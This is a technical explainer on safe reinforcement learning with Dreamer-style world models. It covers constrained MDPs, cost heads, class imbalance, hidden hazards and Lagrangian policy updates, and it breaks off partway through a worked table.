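# Safe reinforcement learning with Dreamer-style world models

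## Constrained tasks, world models and learning in imagination

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward. The agent has to make mistakes to learn from them, which matters little in a video game but a great deal on a robot. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of the field that tries to limit the harm an agent causes, both during training and once the policy is trained. Limiting harm during training is harder.

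Dreamer is a family of agents that do most of their practice inside a learned world model, a network that predicts what follows from the agent's actions. The agent trains its policy on short sequences that this model generates, which is called learning in imagination. This is useful for safety because a collision inside the model hurts nobody. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that standard methods with neither a world model nor a store of past experience must keep running into hazards to keep learning about them. They singled out methods with a memory or a model as especially interesting for that reason.

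### Reward and cost as separate signals

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. A CMDP adds a second signal, the cost, and a limit on it. In the form that Ray and colleagues use for their experiments, the problem reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d$$

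Here π is the policy, τ is an episode (one attempt from start to finish) under that policy, r and c are the reward and cost at each step, and d is the cost limit, which the designer chooses. The two sums are the return and the cost return. Cost is usually 1 on a step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise, so the cost return counts unsafe steps. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, though most work on Dreamer agents uses one.

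The definition varies a little between papers. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) takes both sums over an infinite future and discounts them, so a collision far ahead counts less than one on the next step. A discounted sum is smaller than a plain count, so the same d is a looser limit. The paper still reports its results as plain counts per episode.

Ray and colleagues give two reasons not to combine reward and safety into a single signal by subtracting a fixed penalty for each collision. First, nobody can work out in advance which penalty corresponds to "at most 25 unsafe steps per episode". If the penalty is too low, the agent learns to ignore hazards, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty that produces a well-behaved policy by the end of training does not guarantee good behaviour before then. They add that safety requirements tend to have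 a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further brings no useful gain, and a limit expresses this directly. Many constrained algorithms still penalise cost, but they adjust the penalty's weight (the Lagrange multiplier) during training.

Ray and colleagues address the objection that constraints only move the specification problem, since somebody must still write the cost function and a mistake there gives an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward does. They reply that the techniques for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs, and that a prohibition such as "do not strike a person" should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets. They offer the claim about transfer as a conjecture, and their benchmark does not test it because the simulator gives every agent a correct cost signal.

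The constraint limits only the expected cost, so with d = 25 a policy satisfies it even if it runs nine episodes without touching a hazard and then spends 250 steps of the tenth in contact with hazards. Some stricter formulations limit the worst few per cent of outcomes or limit each state separately, but the plain expectation is standard. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) interprets the constraint as a bound on the probability of visiting harmful states. For a limit of 25 in a 1,000-step episode, that can only mean the chance that a randomly chosen step is unsafe, which is at most 2.5%. The constraint does not bound the chance that an episode contains a collision.

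### Three things that "safe" can mean

A paper may call its agent safe because the final policy meets the CMDP's own criterion of keeping expected cost under the limit. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 in Safety Gym, the suite of simulated robot tasks used to compare most of these methods, and count any agent above it as strictly worse than any below it. This standard is modest, since 25 steps in contact with hazards would be alarming on a real robot.

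Huang and colleagues aim instead for a final policy with almost no cost. They argue that as the cost limit approaches zero, agents trained with earlier methods tend either to exceed it or to stay within it but fail to complete the task. The robot starts each episode clear of obstacles, so it could avoid all cost by never moving. Low cost is therefore only interesting alongside a good return.

Keeping cost low throughout training is a separate goal. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the benchmark, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience any. The cost rate measures this as the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit is 25 per episode, the average cost per training episode is within the limit when the cost rate is at most 0.025.

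An agent can exceed its cost limit during training even if its final policy meets it. LAMBDA, the Dreamer-based method of As and colleagues, finished one navigation task with a cost return of 11.2, under the limit of 25, but its cost rate over training was 0.034. The average training episode therefore exceeded the limit, and a million steps at that rate add up to about 34,000 units of cost. The LAMBDA paper identifies safety during learning as an open question. Ray and colleagues concede that the cost rate does not distinguish steady behaviour from wild swings with the same average, and that a very long run can dilute a disastrous start. Still, it measures cost during training, which the other measures miss, and *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark studies look only at the return and cost of the final policy.

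### The recurrent state-space model

Dreamer's classic world model is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM). Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes models of this kind as internal simulators with four parts: a memory update, an encoder, a predictor of what comes next, and a decoder. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, write the core of the version in DreamerV3 as follows:

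$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

For a robot with a camera, the vector h is the model's memory, which the network f computes deterministically from the previous memory, the previous code z and the last action a. The encoder q uses h and the current image x to produce the current code z, a random sample that contains what is new in the image. The predictor p predicts this code from h alone. Together, h and z form the latent state, a compact vector that represents the robot's situation. Because h carries information forward, the latent state can keep track of a hazard that has just left the camera's view.

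Further networks, called heads, take the latent state as input. One predicts the reward, another predicts whether the episode continues, and a decoder reconstructs the image. Training pushes these predictions towards the recorded data and the predictor's guess towards the encoder's code. Another training term, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the encoder's code towards the predictor's guess. The model could satisfy both matching terms with codes that are trivial to predict but contain no information about the image, so the algorithm switches both terms off once the mismatch falls below a small threshold. When Hafner and colleagues stopped different training signals from shaping the latent state, DreamerV3's performance turned out to depend mainly on image reconstruction and less on predicting rewards and values.

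After training, the model can run without images to produce an imagined rollout. At each step, it uses the predictor's output in place of the encoder's code, the policy chooses an action, and the model updates its memory.

### One training cycle, and where real data enters

DreamerV3 has two more networks beside the world model. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the future return from a latent state. Training repeats this cycle:

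1. The agent acts in the real environment, sampling each action from the actor without looking ahead, and stores what happens in a replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws 16 stored sequences of 64 steps and fits the world model to them.
3. Starting from the latent states of those real sequences, the world model and the actor generate imagined rollouts of 15 steps.
4. The critic learns to predict returns along the rollouts, and the actor shifts towards actions that turned out better than the critic expected.

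The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies this as background planning, which uses the model to train a policy that then acts without search.

Fifteen steps are short beside a 1,000-step episode, which is why the critic is essential. The target for its training is the λ-return, which works backwards from the end of the rollout:

$$R^{\lambda}_t = r_t + \gamma\, n_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R^{\lambda}_{t+1}\big) \qquad R^{\lambda}_T = v_T$$

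The v terms are the critic's estimates, and n is 1 while the episode continues and 0 once it ends. The discount γ is 0.997, and λ, set to 0.95, controls how much the target relies on imagined rewards rather than the critic's estimates. With this discount, the first 15 steps carry only about 4% of the total weight on future rewards, and nearly all the rest comes from the critic. Safe variants work the same way, with a head that predicts cost and a second critic that estimates future cost, so their estimates of danger more than 15 steps away are only as good as that cost critic.

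With the settings used by As and colleagues, LAMBDA trains on 12 million imagined steps for every real episode of 1,000 steps.

An agent that learns in imagination still depends on the real environment. Real observations, actions and rewards train the world model. Real observations also supply the starting point of every imagined rollout, so the agent practises from situations it has been in. In DreamerV3, the critic has an additional loss on real rewards from the replay buffer, with a weight of 0.3 against 1 for the loss on imagined rewards. When the agent acts, the encoder uses live observations. The actor is the only component updated solely from imagined rollouts.

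In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (July 2026) showed more clearly how much this contact with reality matters. They trained DreamerV3 and four other agents on the video game Pong, froze each finished world model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. With DreamerV3, the score fell from −5.5 for the original agent to −20.9 for the new policy, where −21 is the worst possible. The scores for the other four dropped by more. Across 26 Atari games, the policy trained inside the frozen DreamerV3 model did worse than the original agent in 23. In the frozen Pong models' output, the ball sometimes vanished or changed direction for no reason.

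Lu and colleagues suggest that such a model is less a reliable simulator than a source of extra data close to the current policy's behaviour, and that fresh experience keeps correcting it. Their follow-up test only partly supports this. When they froze the model midway through training and kept training the policy, DreamerV3 and one other agent got worse, but a third did not. They also used only one training run per agent, and Atari has no cost signal. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about any policy that looks safe in imagination. If the model needs constant correction from real experience, some of that experience will probably have to come from near the hazards.

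### From DreamerV1 to Dreamer 4

The safe variants build on different versions of Dreamer. LAMBDA extends the first version, which handled only continuous control, such as moving robot joints, and SafeDreamer extends the third. Several changes between those two versions affect cost.

DreamerV1 used a Gaussian distribution for the random part of the latent state. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), DreamerV2 replaced it with categorical variables, each of which takes one of a fixed set of values, and performance on Atari games improved. Categorical variables seem well suited to events that either happen or do not, such as touching an obstacle, but no experiment on Safety Gym isolates that benefit.

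DreamerV3 added ways of coping with numbers of very different sizes. One is the symlog function:

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

The symlog transform leaves values near zero almost unchanged and compresses large ones: 1 becomes 0.69, 25 becomes 3.3 and 250 becomes 5.5. The two-hot critic outputs probabilities over a row of exponentially spaced bins instead of a single number. Its training target puts weight on the two bins nearest the true value, so the size of the learning step doesn't depend on the size of the return. The critic can also represent a return with two separate likely values, which an average would blur. Cost returns plausibly have that shape, with many episodes that incur little or no cost and a few that incur a lot. They can also range from zero to several hundred while rewards stay in the tens.

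Huang and colleagues attribute part of LAMBDA's weakness to its DreamerV1 base, which lacks these adjustments for scale and stability. This explanation is reasonable, but LAMBDA and SafeDreamer differ in both their base and their safety method, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in results each accounts for.

Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), is a larger departure. It replaces the recurrent model with a transformer that generates each video frame in four passes. The world model first learns from recorded video, some of it labelled with actions. The agent then learns to imitate the recorded actions and predict rewards. Finally, the policy improves on imagined rollouts while the transformer stays frozen. The policy update depends only on whether each outcome was better or worse than expected, not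 on how much.

Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing it during training, whereas DreamerV3 had needed up to 100 million steps of play. Its set-up differs from the one that failed in frozen Atari models. Dreamer 4's policy starts from imitation, and a penalty keeps it close to the recorded behaviour, while the Atari policies were trained from scratch. Purely offline training is attractive for safety because the agent can't cause accidents while it trains. However, Dreamer 4 as published has no cost signal, and a constrained version would have to incorporate collision costs into a policy update that discards magnitudes.

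### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym puts one of three simulated robots in a cluttered area, with a new random layout in every episode. Point moves on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car must coordinate two wheels. Doggo has four legs and twelve joint controls, and it has to learn to walk before it can do any of the tasks. In the Goal task, the robot moves to a series of target positions. In Button, it presses the highlighted button, and in Push, it moves a box to a target.

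Several kinds of object produce cost. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can enter but should not. Vases are fragile blocks that it should not touch, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects that it must avoid. In the Button task, pressing a wrong button also produces cost. A task's name gives the robot, the job and the density of hazards, so PointGoal1 is the Point robot on the Goal task at the first level with constraints. PointGoal2 has more hazards and also penalises contact with vases.

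Agents observe their environment in one of two ways. The original experiments used pseudo-lidar, which provides the robot's surroundings already sorted by object type. LAMBDA uses a first-person camera image of 64 by 64 pixels. This can make a task harder, because pseudo-lidar detects objects behind obstacles (noted by As and colleagues), while in the Push task the box hides the target from the camera.

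Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the three standard measures are average return, average cost return and cost rate. Reducing cost can also reduce return. PPO is a widely used algorithm without a world model. Over the 18 constrained tasks, a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty on cost had only 2.6% of standard PPO's excess over the cost limit, but also only 24% of its return. Ray and colleagues recommend dividing scores by PPO's before averaging them across tasks, and for cost they count only the excess over the limit. Policies with cost returns of 24 and 1 therefore both get the best possible score, zero, and only the raw numbers distinguish them.

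*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym after the software connecting it to its physics simulator was no longer supported. It kept the three robots and the Goal, Button and Push tasks, added racecar and ant robots and new tasks such as running under a speed limit, and made the scenes more realistic for agents that rely on a camera. It also retuned the Point and Car robots, which had tended to oscillate. PointGoal1 in Safety Gym and SafetyPointGoal1 in Safety-Gymnasium are therefore the same task with a slightly different robot and different images, so their scores are not directly comparable.

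## Teaching the world model to predict costs

A Dreamer agent can learn from an imagined collision only if its world model assigns a cost to the collision. The world model therefore includes a cost head, which predicts the cost of the current step from the latent state. Its training targets are the costs the agent incurred in the environment, which are stored with each step in the replay buffer.

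### The cost head and the world-model loss

SafeDreamer's cost head sits beside DreamerV3's reward head and decoder. Huang and colleagues train all parts of the model together by minimising a single loss over stored sequences of T = 16 steps:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\alpha_q\,\mathrm{KL}[z_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(\hat z_t)]+\alpha_p\,\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(z_t)\,\|\,\hat z_t]-\beta_o\ln O(x_t\mid s_t)-\beta_r\ln R(r_t\mid s_t)-\beta_c\ln C(c_t\mid s_t)\Big)$$

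Here s is the latent state (h and z together), x is the image, and r and c are the observed reward and cost. O, R and C are the probabilities that the decoder, reward head and cost head assign to the observed image, reward and cost. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Sg, for "stop gradient", marks a quantity that the update treats as fixed, so only the other side of the comparison changes.

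| Term | Weight | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Regularisation | α_q = 0.1 | Pulls the encoder's code towards the predictor's guess, which keeps codes predictable |
| Future prediction | α_p = 0.5 | Pulls the predictor's guess towards the encoder's code |
| Observation | β_o = 1 | Trains the decoder to reconstruct the image |
| Reward | β_r = 1 | Trains the reward head |
| Cost | β_c = 1 | Trains the cost head |

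Every term except the cost term comes from DreamerV3, which gives future prediction a weight of 1. The negative logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the cost head gives an unsafe step a 90% chance of being unsafe, the penalty is 0.11, but at a 1% chance it is 4.6.

The cost term also trains the encoder and the memory, because its gradients pass back through the latent state. This should push the latent state to keep whatever distinguishes a contact from a near miss, but the other loss terms may outweigh it. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured this imbalance for rewards in DreamerV2. The image loss sums errors over every pixel and colour channel, or 12,288 values for a 64-by-64 colour image, while the reward loss covers only one value. With equal weights, the reward loss was about a hundredth the size of the image loss.

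Raising the reward weight to 10 or 100 made the agent learn much faster on simulated robot-arm tasks. One task was to pull up a lever. With equal weights, the model predicted that the lever would move with the arm when the arm had actually missed it, and it predicted the wrong rewards. A reward weight of 100 corrected this. Removing the image loss made results worse and more erratic. Ma and colleagues did not test costs, but a cost head also predicts a single number per step, and in a fairly safe agent's data that number is nearly always zero. SafeDreamer's β_c = 1 therefore probably gives cost much less influence on the latent state than the equal weights suggest.

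The cost head trains on codes from real images, but in imagined rollouts it uses codes estimated by the predictor. Its accuracy on stored data therefore tends to overstate its accuracy in imagined rollouts.

Cost heads differ in what they output. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) adds a cost head to DreamerV2 that predicts a Gaussian distribution over the cost. This lets the model spread the expected cost over several consecutive steps when the timing of a violation is uncertain. A separate classifier predicts whether each state is a violation, which reduces the safety critics' tendency to overestimate future cost. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for robot arms, has a head that also takes the next eight planned actions as input and predicts the chance of hitting an obstacle at each one, before the world model generates any of those steps.

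### When unsafe steps become rare

LAMBDA's cost head is a binary classifier that outputs the probability that a step is unsafe. As et al. chose this form because they knew Safety Gym's cost is either 0 or 1. They also noted that the classifier becomes harder to train as the agent becomes safer, because the agent encounters fewer unsafe states and its data become less balanced.

As LAMBDA's policy improved on PointGoal2, unsafe steps became rarer. They made up about 4.3% of all training steps but only 0.9% of the final policy's steps. For an agent that just meets SafeDreamer's limit of 2 unsafe steps per episode, the share is 0.2%. Old collisions stay in the replay buffer for a while, so the share of unsafe steps in the training data falls more slowly, but many of those collisions come from an early, clumsy policy and may not look much like a skilled policy's near misses.

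Suppose 100 of 10,000 stored steps (1%) are unsafe. One classifier labels every step safe. Another correctly flags 90 of the unsafe steps but also flags 300 safe ones.

| Classifier | Unsafe steps caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything safe | 0 of 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Catches most danger | 90 of 100 | 300 | 96.9% | 93.5% | 0.37 |

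Plain accuracy ranks the useless classifier highest. Balanced accuracy and the F1 score both rank the classifiers sensibly. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on safe and unsafe steps, and the F1 score combines the share of unsafe steps caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

A cost head outputs probabilities, which makes the failure harder to see. If 1% of steps incur a cost and the head predicts 1% for every step, its average loss is only 0.056, and its predicted total for a 1,000-step episode is 10, which matches the true average. But it assigns the same cost to driving into a hazard as to driving around it, so the policy learns nothing about avoiding danger. To tell the two apart, the head has to learn from the 1% of examples that raise its output, despite the downward pull of the other 99%.

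LAMBDA's answer is to give unsafe steps more weight in the classifier's loss. With a weight w on unsafe steps, the output that minimises the loss in a situation with a true risk p is

$$\hat p=\frac{w\,p}{w\,p+(1-p)}$$

With w = 10, a risk of 20% becomes a prediction of 71%, and a risk of 1% becomes 9%. The rare examples now have more influence, but the probabilities are too high. An agent that adds them up as expected costs would estimate 92 unsafe steps, far above a limit of 25, in an episode that contains only 10. Some bias towards caution may be welcome in a safe agent, but too much can stop it from attempting the task.

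SafeDreamer's experiments give some support for weighting unsafe steps more heavily in the cost loss, but they are not decisive. This weight is separate from β_c, which scales the cost term as a whole. Huang and colleagues varied it while training the version of SafeDreamer that learns its policy in imagination, for one million steps on SafetyPointGoal1 and two million on SafetyPointGoal2. They conclude only that a higher weight "might aid" in reducing cost, suggest that it does so by countering the imbalance between safe and unsafe steps, and recommend tuning it for each environment. The best weight presumably also changes during training, as the share of unsafe steps falls.

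One way to set the weight automatically is to use the ratio of common to rare examples, which would be 99 in the example above. *SafeDojo* uses this rule for its task-success classifier, where successful frames are also rare, but not for its cost head. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) instead stores safe and unsafe experience in two buffers and samples from them in a chosen ratio, so the safety predictor keeps training on violations long after the agent has stopped committing them. This also keeps newer data from crowding out old collisions, which a weight in the loss cannot do. A method that needs a yes-or-no answer can also move the threshold. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) trains an obstacle classifier on latent states and then calibrates its threshold on data held back from training.

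Weights and sampling cannot make up for hazards that the agent has never encountered. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate cost model for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. After 30,000 steps of initial experience, the model identified only 20–30% of the hazardous states, and it took about 500,000 training steps to reach a good F1 score. A policy trained in imagination with the early cost model would pass through most hazards without penalty.

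### Small hazards in images

The cost head can only use information that the latent state keeps from the image. In SafeDreamer, the random part of the latent state has 48 variables with 48 possible values each, so it can carry at most about 268 bits of new information per frame.

Two of SafeDreamer's ablations, experiments that remove or change one component, test this part of the system. On SafetyPointGoal1, removing the reconstruction loss made the return rise more slowly and kept the cost from falling. On SafetyPointGoal2, which has more obstacles, enlarging the random part of the latent state led to larger reductions in cost. Huang and colleagues conclude that the cost head depends on how well the model perceives the scene, particularly in visually complex environments.

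A larger latent state could plausibly help the world model encode small hazards, because it leaves more room for fine details. An obstacle that covers 4 by 4 pixels takes up 0.4% of a 64-by-64 image. The reconstruction loss gives only a weak incentive to encode it in each frame where it is visible, and the cost signal marks it only on the rare steps when the robot touches it. The regularisation term also matters, because it favours codes that are easy to predict. Hafner and colleagues note that extracting fine details requires weak regularisation when individual pixels matter, whereas complex 3D scenes need stronger regularisation to discard irrelevant detail. Safety Gym has some of both features, and SafeDreamer keeps DreamerV3's small weight on this term.

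Reconstruction handles small objects poorly, because an error of a few pixels barely changes a loss dominated by floor and sky. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) removed DreamerV3's decoder and instead trained the latent state to match the encoder's features of the image. Their loss also penalises features that duplicate one another. They tested their agent on five control tasks with shrunken objects, such as a ball at a twelfth of its normal size and a reaching target at a third. It clearly outperformed DreamerV3 on these tasks and roughly equalled it on standard ones. Randomly shifting the training images, a common aid for models without decoders, made the agent worse at the small-object tasks. Removing the decoder without replacing it gave poor results on the standard tasks.

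SafeDreamer's ablation resembles that last case because it removed the main source of information about images without replacing it. It therefore shows that the latent state needs a strong visual training signal, but not that pixel reconstruction is the best one. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that it is. Its model predicts its own continuous representation of the next observation, and matched Dreamer on the survival game Crafter without reconstructing images.

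It is also easy to read too much into results from a single task. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, reports that stopping the image signal from shaping the latent state lowered performance on 51 of 55 games and raised it on 3. Stopping the reward signal lowered performance on 22 games, raised it on 15 and tied on 18, so a test on only one game could have suggested that the reward signal helps, hurts or makes no difference.

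SafeDreamer tests reconstruction on one task and latent size on another, both with static obstacles. These tests don't establish whether the latent state has to meet the same requirements when obstacles move, as the gremlins do in the Button task. They also don't isolate the cost head. Without reconstruction, the agent learned the task more slowly, so the high cost may come from worse predictions of movement or a worse policy as well as from unrecognised hazards. Measuring how many unsafe steps the cost head identifies on held-out data, with and without reconstruction, would separate these explanations.

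### What the camera cannot see

A training signal cannot recover information that is missing from the observations. In PointPush1, for example, the box hides the goal from LAMBDA's camera. LAMBDA's return was about a fifth of what standard PPO achieved with pseudo-lidar, which the box does not block. LAMBDA's cost return of 21.4 still met the benchmark's safety criterion, even though the agent had not learned the task.

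Yarden As and colleagues tested whether the safety constraint caused LAMBDA's failure. A version that ignored cost also failed. When they made the box partly transparent so that the goal was visible through it, LAMBDA solved the task while staying within the cost limit. The experiment involved a hidden goal rather than a hidden hazard, but the cost head uses the same latent state as the reward head, so it would lack information about a hidden hazard in the same way.

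LAMBDA worked despite other gaps in its observations. In the Goal tasks, the robot typically turned on the spot until the goal came into view. LAMBDA also learned to make the four-legged Doggo robot walk without measurements of its joint angles. However, a robot pushing a box cannot look around the box without interrupting the task.

Huang and colleagues give the agent a rear camera as well as a front one, following Safety-Gymnasium's revised camera arrangement. The rear camera helps with obstacles behind the robot, which matter when it reverses, but a box can still block the robot's view. SafeDreamer solved SafetyPointPush1 with almost no cost, but DreamerV3, which has no safety mechanism, earned a similar return under the same conditions. SafeDreamer's success where LAMBDA was reported to fail could therefore come from the extra view, the newer world model or the changes to the simulator.

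Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied hidden dangers with a real robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C, which an ordinary camera cannot measure. A simple classifier using a Dreamer model's encoding of the colour image detected overheating with 87% accuracy, but its balanced accuracy was only 63%. They then used world models to control a shield, a separate check that replaces a proposed action when it predicts danger. With colour images alone, the shield failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With a thermal camera added, it lifted the pan every time.

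The remedy was to keep the colour camera as the only input but train the latent state to reconstruct thermal images too. The shield then lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The encoded colour images contained no more information about overheating than before, and the shield stepped in earlier and at more variable temperatures than the one with the thermal camera. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but it couldn't tell how close the danger was. For a cost head, this means a sensor available only during training can still improve the model's predictions about the effects of actions.

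In another experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice, so the danger was not visible until it was too late to prevent a spill. A model with only a colour camera, of a different design from Dreamer, recognised spilled rice almost perfectly. Yet for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, it had predicted a spill probability below 20%. Kim and colleagues lowered the shield's threshold to compensate, which reduced spills to 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle, but the arm also refused to pour in 82% of trials with an empty one. A cost head can therefore be very accurate about the present step and still give poor warnings, and its score on stored data reflects only its accuracy about the present step.

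### Computing cost from a known rule

In one group of tests, where the observation is a short list of numbers rather than an image, SafeDreamer reconstructs the observation from the latent state and calculates the cost from that, instead of using the cost head's output directly. For example, if the observation includes the distance to a hazard, the cost is 1 when the predicted distance is less than the hazard's radius.

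This removes the class imbalance, since there is no cost classifier to train and every step, safe or unsafe, helps the model learn to predict distances. It also avoids the small errors of a learned cost head, which may output a slightly positive number even when the agent is completely safe. An error of 0.002 per step adds up to 2 over a 1,000-step episode. Huang and colleagues set the cost limit at 2 in the image tasks partly because, with a limit of zero, such errors could make their planner reject every possible course of action. They set it at zero in the tasks with a known cost rule.

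The rule is prior knowledge that an agent learning only from the cost signal doesn't have, so the results on these tasks are weak evidence of how well SafeDreamer learns costs. As and colleagues had proposed adding such knowledge to LAMBDA, and suggested that an agent with a known cost rule might learn to satisfy its constraints entirely in imagination, without violating them in reality. The agent would still need an accurate model of how the robot moves near hazards, and someone would have to write the rule in terms of quantities the model reconstructs. That is easy for the distance to a circle on the floor and much harder for a collision that appears only as a change in pixels.

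## Updating the policy under a cost limit

A predicted collision changes the agent's behaviour only when a training step uses it to update the policy. LAMBDA makes these updates using trajectories imagined by its world model, as does BSRP-Lag (background safety-reward planning with a Lagrangian method), one of SafeDreamer's three variants. Huang and colleagues offer BSRP-Lag for settings where the agent has no time to search over action sequences before each move.

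Like DreamerV3, both methods train on imagined rollouts of 15 decisions, but the loss function for their actors weighs estimated cost against estimated reward.

### The λ-return for cost

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, keep the reward and cost critics separate because the weight on cost may change rapidly during training. A single critic trained on reward minus a penalty for cost would be out of date after every change.

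The target for the cost critic is a λ-return, which has the same structure as the one for reward:

$$C^{\lambda}_t = c_t + \gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,v^{c}_{t+1} + \lambda\, C^{\lambda}_{t+1}\big) \qquad C^{\lambda}_H = v^{c}_H$$

Here c is the cost head's prediction, the v terms are the cost critic's estimates, and H marks the last state of the rollout. SafeDreamer uses γ = 0.997 and λ = 0.95, as it does for reward. Suppose the robot probably clips a hazard on the third step of a three-step rollout, with these predictions:

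| State | Predicted cost | Critic's estimate | λ-return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.90 |
| 4 (end) | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The calculation starts at the last state, where the λ-return equals the critic's estimate. State 3 then gets 0.9 + 0.997 × 1.0 = 1.90. State 2 gets 0.1 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 1.2 + 0.95 × 1.90) = 1.96, and state 1 gets 0.997 × (0.05 × 1.1 + 0.95 × 1.96) = 1.91. The critic's estimates for the first three states were too low, and training raises them towards the λ-returns in the last column. After that, the critic's estimate for state 1 reflects the cost of the contact even in rollouts that end before it.

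LAMBDA trains its cost critic with a squared-error loss and a learning rate 2.5 times that of its reward critic. To keep the targets stable, it takes the v terms from a copy of the critic that lags 100 updates behind. SafeDreamer uses DreamerV3's two-hot critic for both cost and reward because Huang and colleagues found sparse, unevenly distributed costs hard to predict with direct regression.

The cost critic has to estimate the costs that fall beyond the end of each imagined rollout, and a rollout covers only a small part of an episode. SafeDreamer repeats each action for four simulator steps, so its 15-decision rollouts span 60 steps, or 6% of a 1,000-step episode. LAMBDA repeats each action only twice, so its rollouts span 30 steps. The critic learns about distant costs in stages, because one rollout can pass information back by at most 15 decisions. In SafeDreamer, information about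 a cost 600 steps away needs at least ten stages to reach the present state, and each stage can introduce errors.

### From a limit to a price

With estimates of return and cost return in hand, the algorithm still has to enforce the limit. Ordinary gradient ascent increases a single quantity and has no place for a constraint. The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

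$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda_p\ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \lambda_p\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

J is the expected return, J_c is the expected cost return, and λ_p is the Lagrange multiplier, with a subscript to distinguish it from the λ in the λ-return. If a policy stays within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so a multiplier of zero minimizes the expression and leaves only the return. If a policy exceeds the limit, increasing the multiplier lowers the expression without bound. The best policy under this objective is therefore the one with the highest return among those that meet the limit.

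In practice the algorithm alternates between two small steps. It moves the policy along the gradient of J − λ_p J_c, and it moves the multiplier in proportion to the excess cost:

$$\lambda_p \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_p + K\,(J_c-d)\big)$$

Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for this scheme have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy. If the multiplier changes slowly, the agent may go through many policies that violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect. They also divide the combined gradient by 1 + λ_p, because a large λ_p would otherwise make the policy steps too large.

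### The augmented Lagrangian

LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag use a smoother version. In the plain Lagrangian, the result of the inner minimisation jumps from J to minus infinity as a policy crosses the limit. As and colleagues soften the jump by adding a term that keeps the new multiplier close to its current value λ_k. With Δ = J_c − d for the excess cost, the inner problem becomes:

$$\min_{\lambda_p\ge 0}\; J - \lambda_p\,\Delta + \frac{1}{2\mu}\,(\lambda_p-\lambda_k)^2$$

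The penalty coefficient μ controls how far the multiplier can move in one update. Setting the derivative with respect to λ_p to zero gives λ_p = λ_k + μΔ, or zero if that is negative. Substituting this back into the expression leaves J − Ψ, where:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max(0,\;\lambda_k+\mu\Delta) \qquad \Psi=\begin{cases}\lambda_k\Delta+\dfrac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2 & \text{if } \lambda_k+\mu\Delta\ge 0\\[2mm] -\dfrac{\lambda_k^2}{2\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

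(The LAMBDA paper prints the coefficient of the added term as 1/μ, but its own update rules follow only from 1/(2μ).)

Take a multiplier of 0.5, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and a limit of 25:

| Estimated cost | Excess Δ | New multiplier | Penalty term Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.05 × 25 = 3.75 |
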